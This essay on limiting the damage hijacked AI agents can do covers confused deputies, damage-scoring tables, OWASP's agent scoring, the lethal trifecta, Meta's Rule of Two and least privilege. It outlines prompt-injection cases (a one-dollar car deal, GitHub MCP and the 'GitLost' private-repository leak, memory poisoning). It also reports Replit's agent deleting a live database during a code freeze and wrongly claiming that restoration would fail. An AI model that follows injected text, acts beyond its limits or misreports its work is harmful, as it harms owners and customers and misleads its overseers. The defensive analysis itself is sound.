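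David C concludes that designers should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. For example, a bank's transfer limit stops a $50,000 payment whether the request came from the account's owner, a hijacked model or a thief.

A model can be easy to hijack but give an attacker access to almost nothing useful. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), lists the takeover of a model and the access it has as separate risks. It groups prompt injection with older attacks that smuggle in instructions or exploit a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority. It matches "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too much freedom to act, with unauthorised actions and privilege escalation.

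### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there.

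The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers three obvious repairs. The compiler cannot reject file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot reject everything in SYSX either, since somebody with legitimate access may want output there. A ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one was added. All three repairs filter the input, and they have much the same problems as lists of forbidden phrases used to protect a language model.

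The code that produced the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX. Nobody had changed that code or widened its inputs. The same thing can happen to an email assistant that has written drafts harmlessly for a year and is then allowed to send them.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users who want debugging output give the compiler a capability for the output file, so they can't send the output to the billing records without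 a capability for those records.

Capabilities solve less of the problem for a language model. Tymshare's programmers knew which output belonged to the user and which to the company, and lacked only a way to express it. A hijacked model misidentifies whose purpose it is serving, so it will use a capability for sending mail on the attacker's behalf. Capabilities can still limit the authority a model holds during a given task. David C passes on a rule for this from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to search the owner's mail, so the assistant should not be able to search it while reading the stranger's message.

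### Permission, effective reach and skill

A list of permissions often understates what an agent can do. SC Media's *Excessive agency in AI* describes a plug-in that was designed to read an inbox but can also send and delete messages. A developer can correct the list by checking what the plug-in does.

The agent can also act through other people and systems, which is harder to see. Suppose a company's bookkeeper pays any invoice that the director forwards with the word "approved". An assistant that can send mail from the director's address can spend the company's money, even without a payment tool. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker takes over an agent whose only permission is to report a warehouse's stock. The agent reports a shortage of a critical part when the shelves are full. A central planning agent acts on the report and has other warehouses ship their stock there, which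 creates shortages elsewhere.

A model's skill, meaning what it manages to do with the access it has, is separate from the access itself. A model that can run commands on a server but writes poor code may not accomplish much, while a better model with the same permissions might find a password in a log file and know how to use it. Skill can change overnight when the developer switches to a newer model, even if nobody edits the permission settings, and nobody may think to review them.

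A worst-case estimate should not rely on the model's current lack of skill to limit the damage, particularly since an attacker can spell out the missing steps in the injected text. Estimating what the agent could reach with competent instructions takes more work than reading its list of permissions, but the estimate will stay valid for longer.

### Why effort drops out

The software metric divides damage by effort, and on the mail servers effort affected the ratio because it varied with the account an attacker needed. An agent that reads untrusted text often has no such access levels, so one successful text gives the attacker access to all of the agent's tools.

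Write e for the effort of the easiest successful injection, and d₁ and d₂ for the damage possible with two of the agent's tools. Their contributions to the attack surface are d₁ ÷ e and d₂ ÷ e, and the comparison between them is

(d₁ ÷ e) ÷ (d₂ ÷ e) = d₁ ÷ d₂

Hijacking an agent takes the same effort whichever of its tools the attacker then uses, so the ranking of those tools depends on damage alone. Effort still matters when comparing two agents, because one may be much harder to hijack than the other.

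Blocking some sources of input makes a successful attack less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage an attack can do. Suppose an assistant reads messages from ten outside firms, and each has a 1 per cent chance of delivering a successful injection this year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. Blocking five of the firms nearly halves that chance, to 4.9 per cent, but the worst outcome stays the same even if only one firm is left. The owner would have to block all ten to make injection from outside impossible.

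Removing the most damaging tool immediately reduces the worst outcome to whatever the next most damaging tool allows. The worst outcome stays the same if another tool can also lead to it, as sending mail can in the company whose bookkeeper acts on emailed requests.

This assumes that effort is roughly equal across tools, which is only an approximation. Training may make a model more reluctant to send money than to file a message. But if an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to obtain a payment, and the payment does a thousand times as much damage, the payment tool still contributes a hundred times as much as the filing tool. Differences in effort change the ranking only when they are about as large as the differences in damage. A tool that works only after the owner enters a code on a phone is an exception, because the injected text cannot supply the code.

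### Scoring an email assistant

Manadhata and colleagues could use privilege as a stand-in for damage, but privilege is too coarse a measure for an agent, whose tools may all run under one account and still differ greatly in the harm they can do. Five properties cover most of the difference: whether anyone can reverse the action, how many people it affects, how much money it costs, how secret the exposed data are, and how quickly it does its harm. Speed matters because an owner who notices an attack in time can sometimes stop it halfway.

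The scale below is an illustration and not a published standard.

| Property | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | one click restores everything | some work restores everything | partial recovery, or only with others' help | no recovery |
| People affected | nobody | the owner | 2 to 100 | more than 100 |
| Money | none | up to $100 | up to $10,000 | more than $10,000 |
| Secrecy of exposed data | no exposure | trivial details | private matters | passwords, bank or medical records |
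| Speed of harm | over a day | within a day | within an hour | within a minute |

In this example, a small business owner with about eighty correspondents has an AI assistant that can search and read mail, write drafts, send mail, permanently delete mail and pay up to $20,000 in invoices a day. The scores follow David C's rule and assume that the attacker can use each tool directly.

| Tool | Reversibility | People | Money | Secrecy | Speed |
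|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pay invoices | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Send mail | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete mail permanently | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Write drafts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading scores 3 for reversibility because nobody can take back a password once an attacker has seen it. Sending scores 1 for speed because a fraudulent message does most of its harm after the recipient acts on it. Sending scores 3 for people because the assistant can write to anybody.

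The next table adds up each row, first with equal weights and then with one property counting three times as much as the others.

| Tool | Equal weights | Money × 3 | People × 3 | Reversibility × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | 11 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| Pay invoices | 9 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Send mail | 8 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Delete mail permanently | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Write drafts | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

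Reading mail is the most dangerous tool when all the properties have equal weight. Payments overtake it once money counts for more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the other properties. Sending moves from third place to second if the number of people matters most, and permanent deletion moves from fourth to joint second if reversibility matters most. Drafting ranks last under every weighting. The owner can safely conclude that drafts can do little damage, but the order of the other four tools depends on what the owner would most hate to lose. The ranking of the two FTP servers depended on the same kind of judgement.

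The totals also leave out detail that the rows include, so for a real agent I would trust the rows more. A score of 3 for money covers both $11,000 and $11 million. Deletion gets almost all of its 7 points from two properties, while sending gets its 8 from four. The 11 for reading is justified only if the attacker can get the contents out of the mailbox, which depends on the agent's other tools.

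Multiplying the factors instead gives developers an incentive to withdraw access, because doing so visibly lowers the score. Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* describes a scheme by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that rates criticality, autonomy, permission and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ratings. A product of 25 or more counts as high risk. If the other three factors are rated 2, lowering permission from 4 to 1 cuts the product from 32 to 8, which moves the system from high risk to medium.

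### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has published a more detailed scheme for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which engineers use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10, and adds to that base according to the features of the agent:

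score = (base + (10 − base) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat) × mitigation

The factor sum adds up the scores for ten features, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictable behaviour, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The threat value is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation value ranges from 1.00 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

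OWASP barely distinguishes between attacks that have only been demonstrated and attacks already in use, because prompt injections are often written in plain language and need little technical preparation. This fits the argument that agent risks differ little in how much effort an attack takes.

The last column below applies OWASP's formula to three of its worked examples with the tools factor set to 0 and everything else unchanged.

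| OWASP's scenario | Base | Factor sum | Score | Score with tools at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| False data make a water treatment agent shut off a city's supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, so that its answers are inaccurate | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 (already 0) |

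Tools make up only a tenth of the factor sum, so removing all of them barely changes the result. But an assessor who removed the tools should also lower the base score, because OWASP tells assessors to rate the impact on other systems by everything the agent can reach. The base score therefore accounts for most of the damage. Some of the ten added features, such as broad tools, increase the harm an attack can do, while others, such as unpredictable behaviour, mostly make a failure more likely.

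All ten of OWASP's worked examples score between 7.1 and 10.0, although their base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. The example in which a city loses its water scores 9.2, slightly below the 9.3 for one in which an attacker uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive. Both scores are in the critical band, and OWASP warns against treating differences within a severity band as meaningful. Even so, a measure of possible damage should distinguish harm to a city from harm to one executive, and OWASP's score doesn't account for the number of people affected.

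OWASP's practical advice is closer to the argument for limiting access. When an agent's features add more to the total score than the base score does, as with the assistant whose goal shifts, OWASP recommends restricting autonomy, tools and memory before fixing the underlying flaw. In that example, fixing the flaw completely would reduce the base score to 0 but still leave a total of 6.3.

In an earlier study, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used four standard systems to rate 56 attacks on language models without reference to a particular deployment, and they also found that the scores varied little. Three language models assigned the scores and the researchers reviewed them, so some of the similarity may come from the raters. But similar scores are also to be expected, because the severity of a prompt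 injection can't be determined without knowing what the model can do.

### A one-dollar car, a refund and a deleted database

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, had a customer service chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a user named Chris Bakke told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. The Decoder reports that another user posed as a manager and got the chatbot to lower the price of a different car from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a weekend at a resort.

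Bakke had hijacked the model about as completely as anyone could. Futurism reports that the dealer did not honour the offer, and Gizmodo found that the dealer could undo everything the chatbot had done. The head of the company that supplied the chatbot said that people had tried for hours to make it misbehave and that it never disclosed confidential data. He had an interest in saying so, but the outcome is consistent with the chatbot only being able to talk. If it had also had a tool for issuing sales contracts, the same conversation could have led to a legal dispute for the dealer.

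A model's words alone can also cost people money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy page, which the answer linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

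In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. The tribunal never learned what kind of software it was, so it may not have been a language model.

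The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, not contract. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on the chatbot's answer, which would be hard for someone who, like Bakke, had dictated the answer. The sum is small, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. A thousand customers with the same loss would have cost the airline C$650,880. The chatbot could cause such losses without a payment tool because the airline was legally liable for what it said.

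The Replit case involved a tool but no attacker. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he then recovered it himself. Anyone scoring reversibility should therefore test the backup rather than rely on what the agent says about it.

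The code freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by changing what the agent could access. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". Replit also worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. A limit chosen with attackers in mind thus also protects against an agent's own mistakes, which require no effort from an attacker.

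### Likelihood when the damage is equal

Weighting by damage alone ranks two agents with the same access equally, even when one is far more likely to be hijacked. Suppose two assistants can each pay out $20,000. One reads mail only from a dozen colleagues and has a 0.1 per cent chance of being hijacked this year, while the other reads mail from the public and has a 20 per cent chance. The expected loss is $20 for the first and $4,000 for the second, so a company that can afford to protect only one should protect the assistant that reads public mail.

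This objection is right, and it also applies when the damage differs, because a moderate loss every week may add up to more than a large one that almost never happens. Logging failed tool calls, as David C suggests, is one way to make a successful attack less likely, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works and their early attempts may reveal them.

The damage a hijacked model can do is better known than the likelihood that an attack will succeed. Published success rates for the same model can differ widely between tests, and a new attack can make all of them obsolete. New attacks don't change a $20,000 payment limit, provided it is enforced outside the model. It therefore makes sense to use damage to decide which losses are unacceptable at any plausible success rate, and to use likelihood to prioritize the rest.

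### Harm through words alone

A model without tools can also do harm through its answers. In David C's example, the job applicant who hides a line in a CV only needs to influence the model's answer. OWASP describes a website with a hidden injection that makes any agent reading it add phishing links to its report. Because the user asked for the report, they may well click on the links.

The definition of effective reach can cover these cases too, since a reader who acts on an answer is another way the model affects the world. In the terms of the software metric, the answer is an exit point. Its damage potential is the harm that would follow if the reader believed it, scored on the same five properties. A wrong recommendation to interview someone, which wastes an afternoon, would score lower than a wrong dose of a medicine, which may do irreversible harm.

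The definition cannot restore the developer's control over the limit. Someone can set a maximum on a payment tool, but the harm from a sentence depends on who reads it and whether they check it. The developer also cannot remove the answer as they could a tool, because answering is the model's job. The argument for setting the limit on access is therefore weaker for a model that advises than for one that acts.

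An organisation can still decide how much a model's answer can trigger without human review. If a recruiter reads the CVs that the model recommends, the hidden line gains the applicant a second look. If software rejects everyone below a certain score, the model's answer works as a tool and belongs in the table with the other tools. Air Canada could have had its chatbot answer questions about refunds only with the text of its policy page. Customers could still have asked anything, and Moffatt would have read the correct rule before buying the tickets.

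## Why harm cannot be added up tool by tool

Each of the email assistant's scores covers one of its five tools. The damage a tool can do depends on which other tools the agent has, so the sum of the five scores would be a poor measure of the damage the whole assistant could do.

An attacker who hijacks an agent gets all its tools at once and can use them in any order. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and finds that harm in attacks on agents comes from combinations of authorised actions, not from any single action. Adding up entry points made more sense for the mail servers, where each one was another chance for a flaw.

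### The worst outcome of a set of permissions

A measure that allows for combinations has to start from the whole set of permissions. It takes the damage of the set to be the worst outcome of any sequence of actions that the set allows:

D(P) = the largest h(s) over all sequences s that P allows

P is the set of permissions, s is a sequence of actions and h(s) is the total harm the sequence causes. A sequence can repeat an action, so many small harms can add up to a large one. The sequence can continue until somebody stops the agent. If the agent can pay out $20,000 a day and nobody notices for three days, the attacker can take $60,000.

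Suppose a shop owner's AI assistant can read private mail, including customers' records, and shows its answers only to the owner, as plain text. If it were hijacked and had no other permission, it could mislead the owner, which might cost $200 in wasted time. A hijacked assistant that could send mail but not read any could send junk in the owner's name, at a cost of perhaps $500. With both permissions, it could send the customers' records to a stranger, and the owner would face $50,000 in claims and repairs.

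Now suppose the owner connects a newsletter service, which can also send mail to any address. Used alone, it does about as much harm as the first sending tool. Together, the two do only slightly more harm than either one alone, because only a few more junk messages go out before the owner steps in.

| Permissions | Sum of the separate figures | Worst outcome of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Read | $200 | $200 |
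| Send | $500 | $500 |
| Newsletter | $500 | $500 |
| Read and send | $700 | $50,000 |
| Send and newsletter | $1,000 | $600 |
| Read, send and newsletter | $1,200 | $50,100 |

Adding up the harm from each tool separately gives a total that is about seventy times too low for reading and sending, and well over 50% too high for the two sending tools. Economists would call the two sending tools substitutes, and reading and sending complements, because each makes the other more valuable to the attacker.

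Scoring each tool by how much the damage falls without it doesn't solve the problem either. Removing only the newsletter service from the full set lowers the worst outcome by $100, as does removing only the first sending tool. Each tool therefore scores only $100, but removing both cuts the worst outcome from $50,100 to $200. The owner has to compare sets of tools, and twelve tools can form 4,096 sets. Nobody will estimate the damage for each set, so security specialists have looked for a few combinations that are nearly always dangerous.

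### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best known of these combinations in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to content that an attacker can control, and has a way to send that data out. He advises people who combine tools themselves never to give one agent all three.

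Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot give the agent instructions, and without an outside channel the data cannot get out. Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, that were vulnerable to this kind of theft. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. Attackers could presumably still hijack the models afterwards, but they no longer received any data.

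The conditions are easy to meet by accident. A mailbox meets two of them, because it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Willison calls outside channels "almost limitless", since any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. The shop owner's $200 figure for reading alone is therefore right only if the assistant's answers contain no links or images.

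A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub is a site where programmers store code in public or private repositories and discuss it in threads called issues. It provides a server that connects models to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an attack, discovered by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, in which a malicious issue in a public repository could make an agent reveal private information about its user. The server, a single entry in the agent's list of tools, let the agent read strangers' issues, read the user's private repositories and propose changes that other people could see.

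The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who wants to delete files or send a fraudulent payment doesn't need to get any data out, and an agent that can do either may lack one or two of the three conditions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta adapted the trifecta to cover harmful actions as well. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

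- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. A new session begins when the model starts again without any of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

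In Meta's main example, a spam message contains instructions for an assistant called Email-Bot to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can block this attack in three places, and each design removes a different part of what a mail assistant is for. Email-Bot could process mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches it. It could run in a test environment with no sensitive data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

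An agent may also switch between pairs of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access but no access to internal systems, then permanently loses outside communication when it gains access to them. It has used all the same tools over the session, but it can never read a private file and then send it out. The order of actions matters, which is why D(P) covers sequences. The agent must also lose the right to change the internal systems. Otherwise, if a web page has already hijacked it, the attacker can make it delete records without sending anything out.

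In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that Meta's diagram of the rule marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts announcements from a shop's account. It has no private data, but a hijacker could use it to announce a fake sale and direct customers' payments elsewhere. Willison acknowledges that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

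Meta's wording allows a partial answer, because [B] includes sensitive systems as well as private data. If the shop's account counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. But then almost anything worth altering is a sensitive system, and [B] adds little to [C]. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor that finds some of the rule's logic faulty, reads [C] as covering two separate abilities, taking actions and moving data out of the organisation. Separating them makes the gap easier to see, because sabotage needs only an untrusted input and permission to change something that matters, whereas theft needs private data and a way to send it out.

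The table applies both rules to four invented agents.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all incoming mail and customers' records, sends mail to anyone | present | needs supervision | the records leak |
| Reads public comments, posts from the shop's account | absent | allowed, unless the account counts as sensitive | customers lose money to a fraud |
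| Takes instructions only from its owner, can delete the live database | absent | allowed | the agent deletes the database by mistake |
| Reads all incoming mail and the owner's private lunch orders, sends mail to the owner's accountant | present, if the accountant counts as outside | needs supervision, unless the accountant is a trusted recipient | the accountant gets odd messages |

The third agent resembles Replit's, which deleted a live database although nobody had attacked it. Meta says that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task requires. The fourth agent shows the opposite error, since both rules may restrict an agent that can do hardly any harm. Both rules sort agents by the type of access they have, regardless of how much harm those agents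 could do.

Memory causes another problem, because Meta counts properties within one session. Chu describes how a document that an agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The agent may read nothing from strangers in that later session, and so seem to have only [B] and [C], even though the attacker's text is already in its memory. To apply the rule safely, a developer would have to treat the memory as an untrustworthy input unless only trusted sessions can write to it.

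### A private file in a public comment

In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security showed that the same combination could leak private code through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature GitHub had launched that year. A team describes a task in a repository in plain language, and an agent does it without further prompting. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow Noma attacked started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue, reply with a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

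Each permission is reasonable on its own. An agent that answers issues has to read them and post comments, and it may need to consult a related repository. If the agent had been unable to read private repositories, a hijacker could only have made it post a foolish comment. The private text would have stayed inside the organisation if the agent had been unable to post publicly. Because the agent had all three permissions, anyone who could open an issue in the public repository had a possible route to the private code.

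Noma's GitHub issue looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the agent fetched a README file (a description of a project) from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. The model's guardrails blocked the same instruction when it stood alone, but not when the wording made it look like part of the task. Noma used only its own repositories, so the test showed that the attack was possible, not that any criminal had used it.

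News reports disagreed about how much GitHub was to blame. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, titled after Noma's name for the attack, describes a flaw that GitHub could not fix in code and had not documented. GitHub had not added the warning Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Expert Insights puts more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions.

The technical documentation partly supports both accounts. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agent can read only its own repository and public ones by default, so a team must add a credential before the agent can read other private repositories. The attack therefore does not threaten every organisation that uses the feature. But a separate setting, which limits the repositories the agent may read, defaults to "all". If a team keeps that default and adds a broad credential so that the agent can read one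 private library, the agent can read every private repository the credential covers, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

GitHub had designed the feature with hijacked agents in mind. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before Noma's attack, assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has. The agent cannot write to GitHub directly. After it finishes, ordinary software checks whether its proposed changes are of a permitted kind, whether there are too many, and whether they contain things like passwords. Noma's agent posted a permitted kind of comment, and a README would usually contain nothing for a password filter to remove. Checks like these don't track where a comment's text came from, which was the problem in this attack.

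Attackers are already trying such routes. Microsoft (2026) found attempted prompt injections in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. It advises treating a workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has secrets, a tool for reading files or an outside channel. Any one of these is enough, so Microsoft's test is stricter than Willison's. The stricter test seems reasonable for agents that run code, because they may be able to create the missing condition themselves.

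### Open-ended tools

Noma's agent used tools with fairly clear purposes, but some tools have no fixed list of actions, even though each counts as one item on a list of permissions. A shell runs whatever commands the machine accepts. A browser can press any button on any site where the owner is logged in. A stored credential gives access to whatever its issuer allowed, which may include services that the person who gave it to the agent has forgotten.

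An agent with a shell can also gain further permissions. GitHub warns that a hijacked agent with a shell can search configuration files, keys and logs for credentials, then publish what it finds or send it elsewhere. Suppose an agent may run commands on a machine that tests software. A log on that machine contains a password for the company's deployment server, and the deployment server stores the password for the customer database. The agent can therefore reach customers' records, although nobody gave it access to them. The set P in D(P) has to include every permission the agent can acquire, whether directly or through other permissions it acquires.

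*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a cross-tool pivot, in which an agent uses one tool to set up its use of another. For example, the agent might obtain a login through messages and then use it with a cloud service. Each step may look harmless alone, so a monitor that judges single actions can easily miss the attack.

A more skilled model gets further along such a chain with the same access. If a model completes each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes four steps with probability q⁴. That is about 6 per cent when q is 0.5 and 66 per cent when q is 0.9. D(P) is the same for both models, provided the analyst included the chain.

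An agent's actual access can also differ from what its operators intended. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests. A damage estimate based on the intended setup would have counted only harm to the test systems. An estimate of D(P) must start from the limits actually in force, and operators need to test those limits before they run the agent.

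Counting everything within reach can make very different agents look equally dangerous. If two agents each have a shell, a network connection and a machine full of old credentials, their worst outcomes are likely to be equally disastrous, even if one formats reports and the other manages payments, so the owner can't use D(P) to decide which to deal with first. D(P) is more useful for comparing the same agent with and without a restriction. If the report formatter runs on an empty machine with no network access, its shell can still do anything the machine allows, but it has little left to damage.

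### Measuring the path to damage

Engineers who want to calculate such differences need to follow the path from an attacker's text to the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a measure called privilege-escalation distance. It uses a graph whose points are the stages of an agent's operation, with an arrow wherever one stage is allowed to influence another. The distance is the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action:

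PED = the smallest dist(u, π) over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

A higher distance means an attacker has more barriers to get past. A list of tools doesn't show this, but whether the distance reflects damage depends on which actions the analyst calls privileged. In a simplified version of the GitHub workflow, the issue influences the model and the model can post a public comment, so a misleading comment is two steps away. Publishing private code takes three steps, because the model must read a private repository before it posts.

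| Workflow | Steps to a misleading comment | Steps to publishing private code | PED if both count as privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| With a check before every comment | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Without the credential for private repositories | 2 | no path | 2 |

If both outcomes count as privileged, the extra check improves the score and removing the credential does not, even though only removing the credential makes the worst outcome impossible. If only the publication of private code counts, the scores are 3, 4 and infinity, and removing the credential is clearly best. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating a separate distance for each outcome and recording that outcome's damage beside it.

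Each arrow counts as one step unless the analyst specifies otherwise. A review in which a tired employee approves requests without reading them therefore adds as much distance as a firewall that blocks every unknown address. A long path of easy steps may be less safe than a short path with one hard step.

The graph has to record what the model has already read, which a diagram of stages usually leaves out. Otherwise, "post a public comment" is the same stage whether or not the model has just read private code, and the two outcomes in the table would look the same in the graph. With 12 sources that the model may or may not have read, each stage can have 4,096 versions. With 30 sources there are more than a billion, so an analyst would have to group the sources, for example into public and private.

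Calculating the distance also requires knowing every place where untrusted text can enter, every action that could do serious harm, and every way one part of the system can influence another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the graph as fixed for a given deployment. That is reasonable for an agent with a few narrow tools, but an agent that finds a password in a log creates a connection that the graph does not include. The actual distance is then shorter than the calculated one, so the system looks safer than it is.

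Software can also track data while the agent runs, without a complete map of the possible paths. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes decentralized information flow control, in which every piece of data and every agent carries labels. A secrecy label contains a tag for each private source involved. An agent may read a private repository only if its own label includes that repository's tag, and it may write only to places whose labels include all the tags the agent carries. A public issue has no such tag, so an agent cleared to read private code could not post there, even if the comment looked harmless.

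This rule would have stopped Noma's agent, but when GitHub Next wrote its account, the workflows recorded the movement of private data and did not yet block it. GitHub Next acknowledged that the filtering then in use could not prevent leaks between repositories. That filtering applied to inputs, hiding text written by anyone a repository's maintainers had not approved.

Flow control depends on correct labels, and each new source of data needs software that can interpret the data well enough to label it. A team that connects its chat system, for example, has to decide which channels are private and who may see them. The labels also apply only where the software can check them. If an assistant emails a bookkeeper who pays whatever the director approves, the software can check where the email goes but can't control the payment. Someone who knows how the company works has to add the payment to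 the estimate.

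## Giving a model only the access its task needs

An owner who cannot map every path to the payment can still remove permissions from the agent. Removing one from the agent's set of permissions, P, may lower D(P), the worst outcome the set allows, but cannot raise it, because the smaller set allows no sequence of actions that the larger one didn't. The hard part is working out which permissions the agent can do without when nobody knows what its user will ask for later.

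### The principle of least privilege

In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Engineers apply the same rule here, and it limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the idea to Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. In 1974, Saltzer published an article listing five design principles from his work on Multics, which he and Schroeder then expanded into the tutorial.

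Their glossary defines a domain as the set of objects that a user or program can directly access at the moment. An agent's domain can therefore shrink and grow while it works. Because the definition covers only direct access, it leaves out indirect effects, such as payments a bookkeeper makes whenever the director approves them by email. A domain is therefore smaller than effective reach, and an owner who minimises only the domain may leave much of the possible damage in place.

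### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

Least privilege works well for a phone app. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, an Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a list. Anyone with the code can check whether the app needs those permissions. If a torch app requests access to the address book, an analyst can search the code and find that nothing uses it.

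A general agent has no code that sets out its steps in advance, because the model works them out as it goes. The same agent may book a flight in the morning and reconcile accounts in the afternoon. No developer knows the task beforehand, and the user who types the request may know nothing about security. Most agents therefore have access to all their tools all the time.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser. Nobody could have written those limits before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent still needs to read the page but no longer needs to write on it. By now it has also read text that an attacker may have planted,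 and that text could influence a model that works out the new limits. Clearing the agent's context first avoids this danger, but the agent loses everything it had learned.

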